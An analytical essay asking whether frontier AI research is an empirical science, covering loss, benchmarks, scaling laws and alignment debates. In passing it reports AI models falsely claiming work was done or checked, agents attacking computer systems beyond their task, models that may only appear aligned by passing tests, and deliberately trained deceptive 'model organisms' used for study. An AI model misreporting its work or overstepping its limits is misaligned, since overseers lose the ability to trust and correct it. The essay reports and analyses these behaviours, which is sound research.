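# Whether Frontier AI Research Is an Empirical Science: Prediction, Commercial Deployment and Company Missions

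## How frontier models are made, and what would make their study a science

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells job applicants that it views AI research as "an empirical science" with "as much in common with physics and biology" as with traditional computer science. The statement appears in its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*, just after a claim that the AI research with the highest impact "will be big science". Big science is research that needs large teams and expensive shared machines, as particle physics does, and Anthropic accordingly describes its staff as one team working on a few large projects. The wording is standard, and also appears in another Anthropic advertisement and in one that the investment firm Index Ventures reposted.

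The largest of these projects are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether their makers practise a science is open to dispute. Anthropic's claim that they do appears without argument in a recruiting text, which has to attract applicants. "Empirical" is a weak description, since a cook who tastes the soup and adds salt also works empirically. "Science" is a stronger one, and Anthropic sells what it studies, in competition with other companies that do the same, while physicists and biologists mostly study things they did not make. Yet because of how developers build frontier models, they often cannot tell beforehand what a new one will be able to do and have to test it to find out, which is unusual in engineering.

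### Data, pretraining and loss

The raw material is text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June, describes a proprietary mix of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. Anthropic's web crawler does not enter pages behind a password or a sign-in. The company then removes duplicates and filters what remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in its description of the training data.

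Pretraining comes next. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, said in a simplified account that a company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which all start out random. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, repeating this across the whole body of text. A model's training compute is the total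 number of arithmetic operations used to train it, written FLOP.

Programmers specify how a neural network learns but not how it should reach a result, so a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For example, nobody enters the rules of grammar or the fact that apples grow on trees. By contrast, most of computer science aims for programs made of separate parts that an engineer can change one at a time with predictable effects.

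The product of pretraining is a base model, and its developers grade it by its pretraining loss. They take text that they kept out of the training data and note the probability (p) that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If three correct tokens got probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.15, their negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.90. The loss is the average of these, 0.90, and most of it comes from the third token. Raising e to the power −0.90 turns the loss back into a probability of about 0.41, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.47. Because probabilities multiply across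 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 on a 100-token passage gives the whole passage a probability about a million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.90 does.

Both numbers are close to real ones. Pachocki gave figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He measured both on code from OpenAI's internal codebase. The conversion to 0.41 and 0.47 assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention in the field. With logarithms to base 2, the same losses would convert to 0.54 and 0.59.

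Loss has a second reading, as a measure of compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because it needs to record only what the prediction missed, and at a loss of 0.90 it would need about 1.3 bits per token. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable in principle, and Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know how much. Nor do figures from different companies line up by themselves, since, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score changes with the test text and with the way the software cuts text into tokens. (Perplexity, strictly, is e raised to the power of the loss, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss itself.)

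### The RL stage, testing and release

A base model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. It becomes an assistant largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or another model, or a model trained on people's preferences between answers. Anthropic recruits workers through outside platforms to state such preferences and to try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies call everything after pretraining "post-training". Anthropic (2026) advertises for engineers to take its base models through that process and deliver the Claude models that customers use.

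The RL stage can change what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The things he says this stage teaches include solving science problems, writing code and being helpful, honest and harmless. By his figures, as summarized by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the stages.

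Developers test models both during and after training. They save snapshots of the model along the way, and Anthropic's card mostly reports tests of the final one. For Mythos 5 the company tested, among other things, whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, break into computer systems, or do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. For the last of these, Anthropic had Claude search a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version by its staff for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. It did not rely on exam-style tests, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. In 41 of the 886 uses the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not. The company gave examples of these failures as a significant reason for judging that Mythos 5 could not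 yet replace its researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reached findings consistent with the company's own on this question.

A company can release the same model to different users on different terms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that Anthropic offers under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Customers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

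### Benchmarks and capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as a set of programming problems with automatic tests. It is saturated once the best models score near 100%, because it can no longer distinguish between them. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero has the same problem. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and that it would make little sense to test those older models on most modern benchmarks. As a result, no single benchmark covers the whole history of the field.

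A capability index gets round this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research organisation Epoch AI, which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Epoch AI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates three quantities together: a capability C for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

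score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an index value of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

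The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its table of models up to December 2025, the GPT-4 of March 2023 is at about 126. At that value, the formula gives GPT-4 expected scores of about 2% on ARC-AGI and about 17% on WeirdML, which is why an index needs shallow benchmarks as well as steep ones.

People disagree about how far to trust the distances on such a scale. Epoch holds that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, but it weakens claims about acceleration more than it weakens rankings.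 Epoch itself acknowledges another weakness, which is that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

The index's independence is also worth watching. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and members of its safety team worked on it, though Epoch keeps full rights over the index. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from internal benchmark results, so its values do not match Epoch's public ones. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the AECI, against 158.9 for Anthropic's previous best model. The margins of error, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, mostly overlap.

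### Four tests of an empirical science

An empirical science makes predictions before the results are known, and makes them definite enough that some result could contradict them. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data or training compute, yield predictions of this sort. A forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70 can miss by a measurable amount. Pachocki's expectation of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 is much looser. He writes that he does not know what those capabilities will be, so it is hard to name a finding that would prove him wrong.

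Researchers in such a science also run controlled experiments, changing one thing and holding the rest steady. In AI, they usually train two small models that differ in only one respect, such as the mixture of data, and compare their losses. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, another job advertisement, lists designing, running and analysing "scientific experiments" among the duties. The method gets harder to apply as models grow. A company that has used a vast computer for one training run will seldom repeat the run with a single change, so it has to trust that results from small models hold for the large one.

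Other people must be able to repeat the work. Epoch publishes the code for its index, so anyone can redo the calculation. An outsider who wanted to repeat the training of Mythos 5 would need the computer and the data, and Anthropic keeps the data mixture secret. Even outsiders whom a company lets in may be unable to show what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cost alone would not keep the field from being a science. Physicists have only one Large Hadron Collider, but two teams with separate detectors looked for the Higgs boson there, and in 2012 each could check its result against the other's.

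The remaining test of a science is whether its researchers ask questions whose answers may be unwelcome to them or their funders, and publish the answers anyway. Anthropic's June card contains evidence on both sides. The company published examples of its best model falsely claiming to have checked work, which were unlikely to help sales. But it also relied on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research, and withheld them.

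These are working tests, and philosophers of science have never agreed on a strict definition. In the 1930s Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it, and the demand for predictions that could fail comes from him. Thomas Kuhn answered in the 1960s that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction, and that they mostly solve small puzzles within a shared framework. Anthropic's advertisement ranks "smaller and more specific puzzles" below work with impact, so the company's research could meet Popper's standard and still fit Kuhn's description poorly. Larry Laudan argued in 1983 that no criterion separates the sciences from everything else and that philosophers should stop looking for one. Not all recognised sciences pass all four tests. Astronomers cannot run controlled experiments on stars, for example, but their predictions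 are so exact that few people hold this against them.

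## The case for calling it an empirical science

### Every program an experiment

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, also cited astronomy as a precedent in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They wrote that they would have called computer science an experimental science, except that some of its forms of observation, like those of astronomy, economics and geology, do not fit a narrow idea of what an experiment is. They still regarded them as experiments. Anyone who builds a new machine or writes a new program "poses a question to nature" and learns the answer by watching it run.

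One of Newell and Simon's examples is a theorem prover, a program that looks for mathematical proofs. The number of possible steps multiplies at each stage, so a program that tried them all would never finish. A researcher adds a rule for skipping unpromising steps and runs the program to find out whether the rule is good enough. If it isn't, a few runs and a look at the code will show why. Newell and Simon saw no need to build 100 copies and collect statistics, because people had designed these programs and could inspect them.

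They also thought such experiments could test a general statement of the kind many sciences rest on, such as that living things consist of cells, or that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Their candidate for AI was the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns standing for things, and that makes, changes and acts on structures of those patterns. According to the hypothesis, any such machine that is large enough and properly organised can show general intelligence, and anything with general intelligence will turn out to be such a machine.

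Researchers tested whether symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence by writing programs for harder and harder tasks. Chess programs, for example, went from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. To test whether symbol systems were necessary, researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and tried to write programs that behaved the same way. Newell and Simon accepted that the hypothesis could be false, and they counted the lack of a rival theory specific enough to compete as evidence for it.

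Newell and Simon's hypothesis now has a rival in frontier models, which can do much of what the two hoped to get from their programs, though nobody writes symbols or search rules into them. Neural networks run on digital computers, which manipulate symbols, but that isn't enough to save the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon explicitly meant more than that. A defender would have to find something like symbols forming inside the network, and researchers can look for that. A leading idea has lost ground because a different method worked better, which suggests that evidence counts for something in the field.

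### Discovered, not designed

Newell and Simon's programs could surprise them, even though a person had written every line. The modern case starts from the fact that nobody writes a frontier model that way. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the techniques that each target a particular ability, and can make AI look like older software from a distance, mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He describes pretraining as a much simpler process whose results are harder to interpret, and writes that it creates an AI with "hard-to-predict emergent capabilities".

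CSET uses emergence, an idea from the study of complex systems, to explain how neural networks differ from conventional software. A system shows emergence when its behavior is hard to predict from its parts, as with an ant colony or a brain. Cars show much less of it, because a mechanic can replace a broken part with an identical one and know what will happen. Conventional software is like a car, and computer scientists tend to associate emergence with bugs. In a neural network every ability is emergent, as in organisms, though this is unusual for software. The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow is separate from emergence in this broad sense, and is disputed.

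Researchers found one of GPT-3's abilities before they could explain it. After seeing a few examples of a task in its prompt, the model could do the task, although nobody had trained it for that task in particular. Researchers then examined the inner workings of small language models to see how they did this. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy, credits the company's staff with finding a mechanism that seems to drive a significant part of the ability. This mechanism, the induction head, searches the earlier text for a place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. If a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction. Physiologists often work in the same order, and knew that blood clots long before they knew which proteins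 make it clot.

Some abilities stay hidden even after training. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which made models much better at mathematical tasks without any further training. Testers can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can rarely show that it lacks one. An engineer can calculate a bridge's safe load from the drawings, but learning a single fact about a finished model may take a full trial. The RAND Corporation tested whether the models of the time helped people plan biological attacks by having groups of researchers write such plans, some with a model and some without. Writing and scoring the plans took hundreds of hours, and the models did not seem to help. Those results came almost a year after the release of GPT-4.

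Anthropic adds that theory had misled researchers. For a long time, they assumed that training would get stuck in local minima, which are parameter settings that every small change makes worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere, but this mostly did not happen. Theory also did not prepare them for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make gross mistakes.

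All this makes a good case that the field needs observation, but it is weaker evidence that the observations add up to general knowledge. Scaling laws are the field's best evidence of such knowledge. AI systems have also become harder to understand since 1975. Researchers can inspect a network more completely than any brain, and they can copy it, alter one part and run it again. But they see billions of numbers, so they often need many runs and a lot of statistics where Newell and Simon needed a few runs and the code. Newell and Simon already thought their findings were more like those of geology or evolutionary biology than those of theoretical physics. Of the two sciences in Anthropic's advertisement, biology seems the closer match.

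### Experiments that need a large model

In its job advertisement, Anthropic ranks a few large joint projects above smaller puzzles. This makes sense if some properties appear only in large models, because experiments on small models will not find them. Anthropic's 2023 statement makes this argument for safety research. It grants that researchers could in principle do such work on small models, but holds that large models differ from them in kind. It argues that the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. It adds that researchers need to know how each method changes as models grow. Anthropic also expects that, if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing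 evidence of it.

The company also argues that access through a paid interface is not enough, since work on a model's internals or its RL stage requires a model of one's own. This is its weakest point, because outsiders can do such work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. They cannot do it on the strongest models, however.

Particle physics offers a parallel. A collider can make a particle only if its collisions carry enough energy. The Large Electron-Positron Collider, which occupied the tunnel now used by the Large Hadron Collider, searched for the Higgs boson until 2000 but fell slightly short of the energy needed. Running it for another decade at the same energy would not have helped. The many specialists who share one such machine must also agree on a few questions. Anthropic made the comparison itself in 2023, noting that training the largest models still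 cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which left plenty of room for growth.

The parallel fails in one important way. Physicists had described the Higgs boson in the 1960s and could predict how it should behave, though not its mass. Pachocki does not know what his next model will be able to do. He is more like an astronomer who points a better telescope at the sky to see what is there. This kind of exploration is respectable science, but it tests theories less severely than the search for the Higgs did.

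The energy a collider needs for a given experiment is also fixed, while the size of model needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. An experiment that needs a frontier model one year may need only a modest one a few years later. The big-science argument is therefore mostly an argument for running experiments early. Running them early matters a great deal for safety, where the aim is to learn of a danger before many people can build the dangerous system, but much less for curiosity.

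Large experiments also cannot replace small ones. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and much of that forecasting relies on smaller runs. Anthropic's safety plan included deliberately training bad traits, such as deception, into models too weak to do harm, so that researchers could isolate and study those traits. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

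### Testing safety on the real thing

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers could not solve it by reasoning alone, because there are too many possible systems and too many ways for them to fail. They would have to try methods on real models, see what broke and try again. The company admitted that safety research at the frontier might speed up a dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the ones that mattered.

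Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment was, and planned for a range of difficulty. At the easy end, existing methods are already mostly enough. In the middle, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. At the hard end, nobody can control a system more capable than its makers, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. On this view, the difficulty of alignment is something researchers have to measure.

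Anthropic also saw that measuring it may be unusually hard. A model that passes every test may be well behaved or may only be good at passing tests, so the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would make telling them apart "merely very difficult". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a public version of an Anthropic researcher's internal document, makes a related point. Researchers can fix a fault by trial and error when they can check the model's work, but they may have no reliable way to check the work of a system smarter than they are. The experimental method would then fail where the stakes are highest, which seems to me the most serious limit on the case for calling the field an empirical science.

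Anthropic still holds the research argument. Its 2023 statement remains on its website, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), restated the aim of building carefully while succeeding commercially in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm* quotes his comparison of studying the dangers of early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his description of current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight". But he now concludes that companies should slow the growth of capabilities, to give researchers an extra year or two to study models that are now worth studying. The bacteria comparison is awkward because it implies that safety experiments on the frontier models of 2023 could reveal little about the dangers he now fears most.

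Views within Anthropic on how hard alignment will be have diverged. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale by Anthropic's Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo Moon programme, to P versus NP, a very hard question in theoretical computer science. It describes the Apollo level as still very possible and doubts the hardest level, though it allows that the truth could be close to it. Anthropic's Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, but says that nobody yet knows how to align systems whose work people cannot understand.

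Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it, and the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Amodei's claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pessimistic scenario of 2023, unless the right choices include not building the most powerful systems. Kaplan still writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", so the company has not dropped its range of scenarios, but Amodei, its chief executive, talks as though the pessimistic end were unlikely.

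### Open questions and changed minds

People who call the field a science think it can be one while leaving much unexplained. Newell and Simon ended their lecture by saying that there were many open questions as well as many settled ones. They pointed out that plate tectonics had won acceptance only in the previous decade, and geology was a science well before that. They also did not think that the many diseases without a germ had discredited germ theory, which gives doctors a kind of cause to look for but does not guarantee that they will find it. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that it could not guarantee the success of its current research and that no research programme can.

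Open questions alone are weak evidence that a field is a science, though, since astrology has them too. It matters more whether researchers answer some of those questions and change their minds when the evidence goes against them. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives an estimate of the chance that larger-scale pretraining alone causes a catastrophic problem, which fell from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% about two years later because much larger base models still behaved like text predictors, not agents with goals. Its main concern, the danger of long RL training on tasks such as running a business, did not change because companies had not yet done enough of that training to test it.

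Similarly, Leike wrote an internal memo in early 2025 about his fear that more RL was making models deceptive, and he now says it aged badly. His evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. He also reports that much of a year's work on supervising models in tasks without clear right answers made little progress, and that his team does not really know why.

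Most of these revisions suit a company with models to sell, and Leike calls the auditing measure "very imperfect". But Amodei's change of mind in September 2026 went against that commercial interest. One of his two reasons was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems outside their assigned task.

### Making the thing one studies

A common objection is that an empirical science explains things that already exist, while AI researchers make new ones. On this view, nuclear physics is a science, but building a bomb is a project that uses it, and building a few cars to compare how well they run is not physics.

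Synthetic chemistry is the best reply to the objection that an empirical science can't make what it studies. Chemists make molecules that have never existed and then study them, and the French chemist Marcellin Berthelot wrote in the nineteenth century that chemistry creates its own object. In 1962 Neil Bartlett found that platinum hexafluoride could pull an electron from an oxygen molecule, and he noticed that removing one from a xenon atom takes almost the same energy. Most chemists believed that xenon, a noble gas, would not form compounds. Bartlett mixed the two gases and got a solid compound, which showed that this belief was false. Newell and Simon defended their own work on similar grounds, complaining that society thinks people build computers only for their economic use, when scientists also build them to discover new phenomena.

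The reply works for AI when researchers build a model to answer a question. It doesn't cover every training run, just as mixing a batch of dye doesn't make someone a scientist. It also depends on researchers publishing their methods, which chemists take for granted. After Bartlett published what he had done, chemists at another laboratory made a different xenon compound within months. A company that publishes what its model can do but not how it made the model is like a chemist who reports a substance's properties but not its synthesis.

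## The case that it is craft or engineering without a science

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to Synced (2017), a technology news site. He was speaking at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, where he was accepting a prize for a paper that had stood the test of time. Alchemists, who came before chemists, could make acids, alloys and dyes but could not explain why their recipes worked.

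In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then a leader of AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and airplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Neural networks worked, but there was no mathematical guarantee that training would settle on a good solution, so most researchers dropped them for more than ten years in favor of methods they could prove things about. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

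Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that he did not think "the problem is one of theory", and granted that alchemical methods speed the field up. He and Benjamin Recht, his collaborator on the speech, explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they mainly wanted better experiments. Empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked, and they wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run. In one of their examples, practitioners adjusted a model's design until the usual training algorithm could fit it. A better algorithm might then do worse on new data because the design had been adapted to the old one, and nobody could tell whether the design or the algorithm was responsible for good results. Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time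 to see whether it still worked, as described in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*.

LeCun is mostly right about the history, but that history doesn't make the field a science. He complained that Rahimi was blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. For 55 years, building steam engines was a valuable craft without a science of heat. The airplane example supports Rahimi's case more than LeCun's. When the Wright brothers found that the published figures for lift did not match their gliders, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured many small wings under the same conditions. They had little theory, but they ran the kind of experiments Rahimi was asking for.

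### What theorists can explain now

Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues think that a theory of neural networks is on its way. But in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), they concede that understanding "remains primitive", that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that the training of large models is still "more alchemy than science". Their careers are invested in such a theory, so their concessions carry more weight than their optimism.

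There are some results, however, including one about how training moves a model's parameters. In a simple case with one parameter x, the loss is a valley given by ½sx², where s, the sharpness, measures how tightly the valley curves. The slope at x is sx, so a training step of size η takes the parameter from x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηs is below −1, and each step lands further up the opposite side than the last, so one would expect training to diverge. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness of real networks instead climbed to about 2/η and stayed there, which is about 200 for a step size of 0.01.

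Theorists later worked out why. The valleys of a real network are not perfect parabolas, and the bouncing pushes the parameters towards flatter ground. Equations based on this closely predict the path of the parameters. Researchers found a regularity, then a mechanism, then a prediction that matched experiment, and much of physics developed the same way. They still cannot explain why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

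Theorists have also studied networks of unlimited width, which behave more simply than real ones, and derived from them how the step size and other settings should change as a model grows. Developers can therefore tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

Deep learning theory still has large gaps. Nobody can reliably calculate in advance how steeply a model's loss will fall with scale, or explain why some training algorithms work better than others on language models. Simon and colleagues list ten such open questions and expect a theory to answer them within a decade.

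Lack of theory alone can't make a field alchemy, because medicine lacks it too. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how they work. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks that neural networks differ from what other scientists study in two ways. Other scientists can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the molecule or the cell, but it is often unclear whether to explain a model's behaviour by its neurons, its training data or its training algorithm. The quantities inside a network also have no obvious meaning, unlike the mass of an electron. Nguyen notes one advantage, that mathematics and code specify a network completely. Medicine also suggests a way forward that doesn't wait for theory. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because of randomised trials, which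 are a form of the better experiments Rahimi calls for.

### A hypothesis that nothing could refute

A field without much theory can still make claims that evidence could overturn. The philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin doubt that the best-known claim in AI, the scaling hypothesis, is one of them. This hypothesis holds that models become more capable as developers train them with more compute. Their 2024 paper, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separates a weak version of it from a strong one.

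The weak version concerns only the loss on text or other data that the model has not seen. It holds that this loss falls as a power law of training compute C:

loss = a × Cᵏ

Here a is a constant and k is a negative number, which they put between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the kind of task. With k at −0.07, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 15%, and with k at −0.35, by about 55%. If the curve went flat, the weak version would be false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that it is testable but call it uninteresting, because nobody would care about loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

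According to the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. People care about this claim, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what point. A new ability in the next model would count in its favour, and if none appeared, a believer could wait for a larger model. Many believers are confident because they think a model can predict text very well only by forming a compact picture of the world that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin grant that there is some evidence for this. For instance, researchers found that a model trained on moves from the board game Othello had formed an internal picture of the board, which affected the moves it chose. But little work had measured whether models become simpler, in the required sense, as they train.

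They are right that the strong version, as it stands, cannot be disproved. If the claim is only that some new ability will appear at some scale, one example would prove it, but failing to find one would never refute it. Pachocki's forecast of transformative capabilities is almost of this kind, though he does attach a loss to it. Proponents could easily make the strong version testable by naming the tasks and the amount of compute beforehand. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend this, along with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they run the experiment.

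One untestable claim doesn't make a field unscientific. Biologists can't say which species will evolve next, but evolutionary theory makes other predictions that could fail. Palaeontologists looking for an animal between fish and four-legged creatures chose rocks of the right age, about 375 million years, and in 2004 found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins. Training a larger model tests the power law for loss in a similar way.

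The claim that these laws are uninteresting is therefore the weakest part of the argument. By the philosophers' own account, developers use them to choose a design by testing small models, and to decide how to divide a budget between more parameters and more data. Researchers can also measure the connection between loss and ability.

The philosophers also worry about whether abilities can be measured at all. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something real. Language models do not show the same pattern, so an IQ score for a model means very little. But most useful tests do not depend on a theory of intelligence. Researchers can check whether a program passes its tests without one, and Anthropic did not need one to search 886 uses of Mythos 5 for false reports of finished work.

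### Aims without a definition

The word "intelligence" is harder to avoid when it is the goal, and several companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give this goal up because they think it makes existing bad habits worse. If nobody has defined the goal, no result can show that a project has missed it. Researchers may report a higher benchmark score without saying which hypothesis it tests, so that engineering passes for a scientific finding. They may also try many things until one works, then present the result as though they had set out to test it.

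Their best example is OpenAI. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either standard without meeting the other.

Nguyen finds the same trouble with "intelligence", for which one published collection lists about 70 definitions. He uses it to explain why experts have reached such different verdicts on AI. One group judged GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI, while LeCun said that AI systems were not as smart as a house cat. In Nguyen's view, they were mostly judging different things, such as the range of tasks a system can do or how well it plans. "Understanding" divides people similarly, since some accept reliable success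 as enough while others also require the right internal processes, or some contact with the world through senses and action. No experiment could settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence.

One could answer by defining AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid some of the problems, but they object that a single grand goal crowds out other worthwhile ones, and that the term "AGI" would keep its associations with utopia and doom however carefully anyone defined it.

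More generally, scientists often work without defining their broadest terms. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, and geneticists worked with genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. They did need exact working terms, and AI researchers have some, including loss and training compute. Vague terms do the most harm when someone uses a benchmark score to support a claim about AGI, which is common in announcements to the public and investors.

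Nguyen points out that AI developers use the same scores to judge their systems and to improve them. Doctors can't adjust a drug thousands of times until it passes its trial, but developers can do something close to that with a model. The model may then score highly without having the ability the score is meant to measure. In one well-known case, image classifiers were much better at recognising cows on grass than cows on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the grass.

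### No second try

Better measurement would not satisfy Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) argues that AI used to be a science because its researchers wanted a theory of how minds work. Newell and Simon's hypothesis about symbols was an attempt at such a theory. In his account, those researchers failed, and most of their successors build very large networks without trying to understand the minds that result.

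His argument begins with the expectation that an AI system able to achieve hard things over long periods, such as finding a cure for cancer, will behave as though it cares about outcomes, and that these will not be the outcomes its developers trained it to pursue. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up with a complicated set of tastes, including one for ice cream that is frozen and not melted.

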